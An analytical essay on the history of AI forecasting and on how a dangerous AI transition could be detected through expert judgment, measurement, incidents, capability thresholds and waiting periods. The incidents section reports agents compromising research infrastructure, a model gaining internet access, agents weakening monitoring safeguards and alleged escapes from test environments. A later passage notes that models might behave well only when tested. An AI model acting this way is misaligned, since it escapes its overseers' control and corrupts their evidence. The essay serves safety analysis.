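Most technology forecasts that researchers have scored were too optimistic, and so were early forecasts about AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence within eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both predictions, but it collects only failures, so it can't show what most researchers believed. Later researchers who remembered such failures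 may have overcorrected.

The recent underestimates resemble the one John Kay described for electronics. Computer chips improved at a steady percentage rate for decades, and people who expect the same absolute gain each year underestimate such a trend. AI's test scores have recently improved in a similar way.

Forecasts of what people would do with AI have more often erred as forecasts about earlier technologies did, by predicting too much change. The radiologists kept their jobs and the novices struggled in the laboratory, much as the Segway worked but few people bought one. Experts in a subject were not reliably better at these forecasts, and George Wise had found the same for predictions made before 1940.

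Forecasters also still seem overconfident, as Kahn and Wiener were in 1967. Within about a year, Todd's 7% chance for a Millennium problem and the researchers' forecast of 2054 both turned out to underestimate the pace of progress. An event that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance also happened, which proves little by itself because about one in 43 such events should. Since all three forecasts missed in the same direction, forecasters should probably have allowed much more room for fast progress.

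## Detecting a dangerous AI transition as it happens

A dangerous AI transition would be a change in AI's abilities that makes severe harm much harder to prevent or undo. One possibility is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI until people can no longer check each generation before the next arrives. Another is AI becoming able to break into well-defended networks cheaply and without help. In either case, the ability could exist for weeks or months before it harmed anyone, and a warning would have to come in that time.

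Newspapers could take years to appreciate the transistor at little cost to anyone. A warning about a dangerous transition is useful only if

time to notice + time to respond < time until the harm is hard to undo.

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and needs three more months to act on a bad result. An ability that doubles every three months could grow eightfold in those nine months, while one that doubles every 15 months would grow by about half.

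### The fire-alarm argument

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Nobody reported it in five of the eight groups of three students, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it 10% of the time.

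Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, used this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks each student tried to look calm to avoid seeming foolish, and took the others' calm as a sign of safety. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

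Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can do, will have no such alarm. Its arrival depends on what the best-informed team knows, but other researchers judge by what they know themselves. They also judge difficulty by their present tools, although those tools improve quickly. In 2017 he guessed that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.

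Impressive results do not settle whether AGI is near, because people can always say that the task was easier than it looked. This was largely true of chess, which IBM's Deep Blue mastered in 1997 with methods of little use elsewhere. Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI seemed really intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky thought those signs would come too late, and predicted that there would be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI".

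He had tested researchers' confidence at a conference where a panel of famous experts agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said that programs would not reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50–60%, and within a few months a paper reported about 70%. The panel's hesitation suggests that its members had not based their confidence on a detailed forecast. This is only an anecdote, told by the man who asked the question, but anyone can put the same question to experts today.

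### Flight and fission

Yudkowsky's historical examples are mostly accurate, but they support a weaker conclusion than he drew. He wrote that in 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that it was 50 years away. Wilbur recounted this himself in a 1908 speech to French aviators. The story is believable because hindsight bias would have tempted him to exaggerate his foresight.

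But Wilbur said it at a low point, after a summer in which the brothers' glider had produced far less lift than they expected. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of some 200 small wings. In 1902 they flew a glider that they could steer reliably, and in March 1903 they applied for a patent. By then they plainly did not expect to wait 50 years. The brothers foresaw their success perhaps a year ahead, though hardly anyone else did.

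Yudkowsky's other main example is Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means they might die of it.

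At the time, nobody had measured whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Within a few months, teams in Paris and New York found that it probably does. Fermi went to Washington in March 1939 to tell naval officers about the possibility of a chain reaction, even though he still thought the danger unlikely. In August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely Szilard's work, telling President Roosevelt that a chain reaction was "almost certain" to be achievable soon. So some experts gave a clear warning more than three years before the reactor and six years before Hiroshima.

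Yudkowsky also wrote that Fermi later said useful nuclear power was 50 years away, but Yudkowsky admitted that he had no citation. He also wrote that Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from fission as "moonshine" in 1933. Rutherford was talking about energy from transforming atoms in general, since nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938.

Both cases support Yudkowsky's claim that outsiders learn late. American physicists held back their papers on fission from 1940, and most people first heard of atomic bombs when one destroyed a city. Neither case shows that insiders fail to recognize a breakthrough until the end. Yudkowsky also chose famous surprises, so his examples don't show how often predictions of "50 years away" were right. He conceded that people had said the same when flight really was decades away.

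### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) doubts that even actual fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky says. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a person sitting with actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily when someone in a vest told them to. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had been reluctant to leave their meals.

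Grace thinks alarms work in several ways, including by waking people up. In schools and dormitories, people leave when the alarm sounds largely because an authority had already required it. Whoever wrote that rule was in no danger at the time and did not look frightened for writing it. Grace concludes that cautious policies are best made "from a distance", before an emergency. On her account, a fire alarm is something people build, so the lack of one for AI may only mean that nobody has built it yet.

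She also thinks people usually respond to danger gradually. For example, someone mentions a smell, someone else agrees, and a third person goes to look, with each step making the next less embarrassing. A small group of scientists worried about the ozone layer before a 1976 National Academy of Sciences report supported them and several countries banned the chemicals responsible. The scientists who called for the moratorium on gene splicing also did so without a single alarming event to point to.

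Grace also thinks it is unclear whether the students in groups were the ones making a mistake. There was no fire, and those who stayed said they had taken the smoke for steam, smog or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Three people's impressions are better evidence than one person's, as long as the three are not copying each other.

However, concern that builds gradually can take years to produce action. Chemists published the theory of ozone depletion in 1974, and governments agreed on a treaty in 1987. A similar process would be much too slow for an AI capability that doubles every few months.

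Events since 2017 give each of them some support. Yudkowsky expected prestigious heads of AI research groups to go on mocking fears of catastrophe until the end. But in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Alarm has become respectable without a single decisive event, as Grace would expect. But there is still no agreement about when to stop, as Yudkowsky mainly predicted, and OpenAI had released a new flagship model three days before Pachocki's statement.

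### Where a warning could come from

A warning could come from expert opinion, from regular measurement or from an accident.

| | Expert judgment | Continuous measurement | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Beliefs about what models can do or soon will | Success on test tasks and in real work | Harm and near misses |
| Who sees it first | Staff at a few companies | The companies and the testers they admit | The company or the victim |
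| How late it comes | Possibly years early, possibly never | Days to months after the ability appears | After something has gone wrong |
| How it fails | Experts disagree and have interests at stake | Tests are too easy, too narrow or unlike real work | The first incident may be too severe to recover from |

Pachocki's warning is an example of expert judgment, as are the staff surveys some developers use to assess a model's risks. In the safety document it published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic reported asking 18 of the employees who used the model most whether it could replace a junior researcher, and none thought so. Such employees know the model's strengths and weaknesses in real work better than any outsider. But they work for a company that would face costly restrictions if they said yes, and their opinions are not independent because they talk to each other every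 day.

OpenAI has asked its researchers, less directly, how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to keep its best coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, then 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so agents multiply each person's output by 100/60, or about 1.7. The question is clever because people find it easier to compare two losses than to estimate their own productivity. Nobody had to give anything up, though, so the researchers faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

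Experts also disagree about what good research judgment is. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly held judgments. Even so, they estimated that researchers would agree with each other on just 77% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The AI model Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%. With so few pairs, that figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than guessing.

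### Measuring how much research AI does

Measurements can detect gradual change that a survey would miss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

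OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents always complete 80% of routine tasks and 15% of hard ones. If 12% of the tasks people delegate are routine, the overall success rate is about 23%. If people learn which tasks agents are good at and the routine share rises to 48%, the rate is about 46%, even though the agents have not improved. If people instead respond to better agents by giving them harder problems, the success rate could understate the improvement. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every month would separate changes in the agents from changes in what people delegate.

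Averages also hide large differences between tasks. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this unevenness jaggedness and argues that developers should measure it directly, partly for safety reasons. A model with a mediocre average could still be dangerous if it excels at breaking into computers.

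The most widely repeated figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), which reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that this counts running time, not discoveries. That is correct, and the survey answer of 1.7 is probably closer to what the agents contribute. OpenAI also says that whatever agents do worst will take up more of researchers' time and slow the rest of their work.

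That bottleneck affects how much warning people get. If agents do a share *s* of research work *k* times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If agents do their share of the work 100 times as fast as people (*k* = 100), research goes about twice as fast when they can do half the work, 9 times as fast at 90% and 50 times as fast at 99%. The overall pace could therefore rise modestly for years and then rise sharply as agents take over the last few tasks. Anyone who waited for a large increase in total progress would notice late, so watching the tasks that agents still cannot do is better. In August, OpenAI's agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

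*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose informative experiments, one of the skills that could remove a bottleneck. In each of eight AI research tasks, a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as twice as efficient. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each task and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt.

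The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and 24 experts. The trend also depends on the measure. Models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Someone who saw only the efficiency figures might raise an alarm that someone who saw only the final scores would consider baseless. Both measures are reasonable, and Jaffe and Sherburn deserve credit for publishing both.

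Good tests are also becoming scarce. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the testing organization METR, concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks make tests more expensive because experts must spend a week on a week-long task before anyone can compare a model with them.

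### Measuring cyber ability

Cyber ability is easier to test than research ability, because a program either gets into a network or does not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can take them over. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

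The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than they should have had. The results therefore overstate what a criminal could do with the public versions against an alert company. But when one model never passes a test and the next always does, there is very little time for a gradual warning, and a test that models always pass can't measure how much further they have improved.

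The public also learned the result late. On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities. It released the model in early September, and the institute published its findings 116 days after that first evidence. The testers may have told OpenAI and the government much earlier, but a private warning would not have helped other companies that needed to defend themselves.

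### Waiting for an incident

Incidents persuade people who distrust forecasts and tests. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its models trained. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and restored the service with more restrictions. It announced the pause on 18 August, according to Axios.

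Two months after the shutdown, a research model gained limited internet access anyway. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now trains them without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In October it reported that two coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI (EconoTimes).

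The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took these events seriously, because idle training time is expensive. They also show that a company that fixes one weakness may still have others. The October report is more troubling, since an agent that disables monitoring also makes the next incident harder to notice. A fall in detected incidents could mean that the models are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection.

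California has sued OpenAI, alleging that agents escaped from test environments at least 80 times. If that count is roughly right, OpenAI had dozens of chances to learn from failures that people survived. Learning from incidents works well in aviation because investigators can study one crash before the next. But it gives no protection against a failure too severe to recover from, and nobody knows whether AI would produce many small failures before a large one.

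### How many alarms would be real

Even a good test would raise mostly false alarms while dangerous models are rare, for the same reason that most of the cables that diplomats flagged were not historic. Suppose 1 in 100 models is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be real.

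A second test of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's errors.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models flagged, of 100 | Safe models flagged, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both tests agree | 81 | About 25 | 77% |
| Either test is enough | 99 | About 965 | 9% |

If developers require both tests to agree, most alarms are real, but they miss 19 dangerous models instead of 10. If they act on a flag from either test, they miss only one but have to investigate more than a thousand alarms. The right choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. A single flag should be enough to justify an extra week of testing, but a developer should require both before abandoning a model that cost billions of dollars to train.

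Real tests are seldom independent. Two laboratories might use similar tasks, or a model might recognize both tests and behave well only during them. Suppose the second test repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms because the two share a flaw. Then 297 safe models fail both, and only about 21% of the alarms are real, which is hardly better than with one test. The most useful second check therefore uses a different kind of evidence. For example, if a model has failed a cyber test, an unusual record of incidents would add more evidence than failing another cyber test would.

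The 15% also depends on how rare dangerous models are. If 1 in 10 were dangerous, an alarm from the same test would be right about 67% of the time. As models become more capable, people should take the same alarm more seriously, but after a long run of false alarms, they will have learned to take it less seriously.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds called High and Critical for abilities such as biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In December 2025 OpenAI treated its model GPT-5.2-Codex as High in biology but not in self-improvement.

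A threshold of this kind is close to the alarm that Grace says people could build. Staff who write the rule before they have a model to protect have no product to defend yet. When a model crosses the threshold, they can act without looking frightened, because they are following the policy. A written threshold also makes it harder for people to decide after each advance that the real danger is a little further off.

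OpenAI's response on 7 August suggests that this can work. It moved work on Astra into more secure environments on preliminary evidence that the model had critical cyber abilities, without waiting for proof. Over the following week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%.

However, OpenAI's researchers mostly moved the spare capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. By the same figures, total computing for this kind of training fell by only about 2%. The threshold restricted the model that seemed dangerous, as OpenAI intended, without slowing research much. If the danger were AI-assisted research itself, such a restriction might do little good.

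Setting a threshold in advance helps only if it measures the right thing and is set at the right level. A rule to act when a computer beat the world chess champion would have raised a false alarm in 1997. A rule to act only when research is fully automated might trigger too late, since research could already be going nine times as fast when agents do 90% of the work.

Somebody must also decide whether a model has reached a safety threshold. In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it later announced that it had met the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. That result is consistent with the announcement, because the definition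 allows human help and doesn't specify how often an intern must succeed. But a sceptic could have used the same definition to conclude that OpenAI had missed the goal. If a safety threshold were worded this loosely, the company would have a lot of room to decide in its own favour.

A better threshold would specify the test, the score, the amount of help allowed, the person who decides and the response. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that safety research can help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky would reply that people who put off such a decision until the evidence is clearer usually put it off again.

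### A waiting period

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a rule that relies less on anyone recognizing danger. He suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law he proposed would also require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

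A waiting period between model generations would pause work by default, whereas most safeguards let it continue until somebody raises an alarm. Testers would therefore have time to investigate without first having to persuade anyone that the situation is an emergency. The delay would also directly slow recursive self-improvement, which depends on each model helping to build its successor.

Critics can object that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is too short, since the UK institute's report on Astra came out 116 days after OpenAI's first evidence. But evaluators who already worked inside the company could start on the first day. Choosing the length is still difficult because the best models double on TasteVal's efficiency measure in about 90 days, so testers might need to finish much faster than they do now.

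The rule would also require judgment, because someone has to decide which models are "much stronger". A company could avoid the rule by releasing many improvements that are each too small to count, or by using a restricted model's ideas without running the model. A threshold based on total improvement since the last review would close the first loophole, but the second would be hard to police without inspectors who could see what researchers do.

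According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones can. But the waiting period would fall mostly on the few developers that build the strongest models and would give their rivals time to catch up, so Sacks's objection applies better to the paperwork than to the delay.

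Letting rivals catch up is dangerous if some of those rivals are in countries that do not adopt the rule. A developer with a six-month lead would lose about half of it during a 90-day wait if a foreign competitor kept working at full speed. Supporters can answer that a lead is valuable partly because it allows time for safety checks, and that a country without a lead would have to negotiate before it could wait. How much of the lead to give up depends on how likely the next model is to be dangerous, which the testers would use the 90 days to find out.
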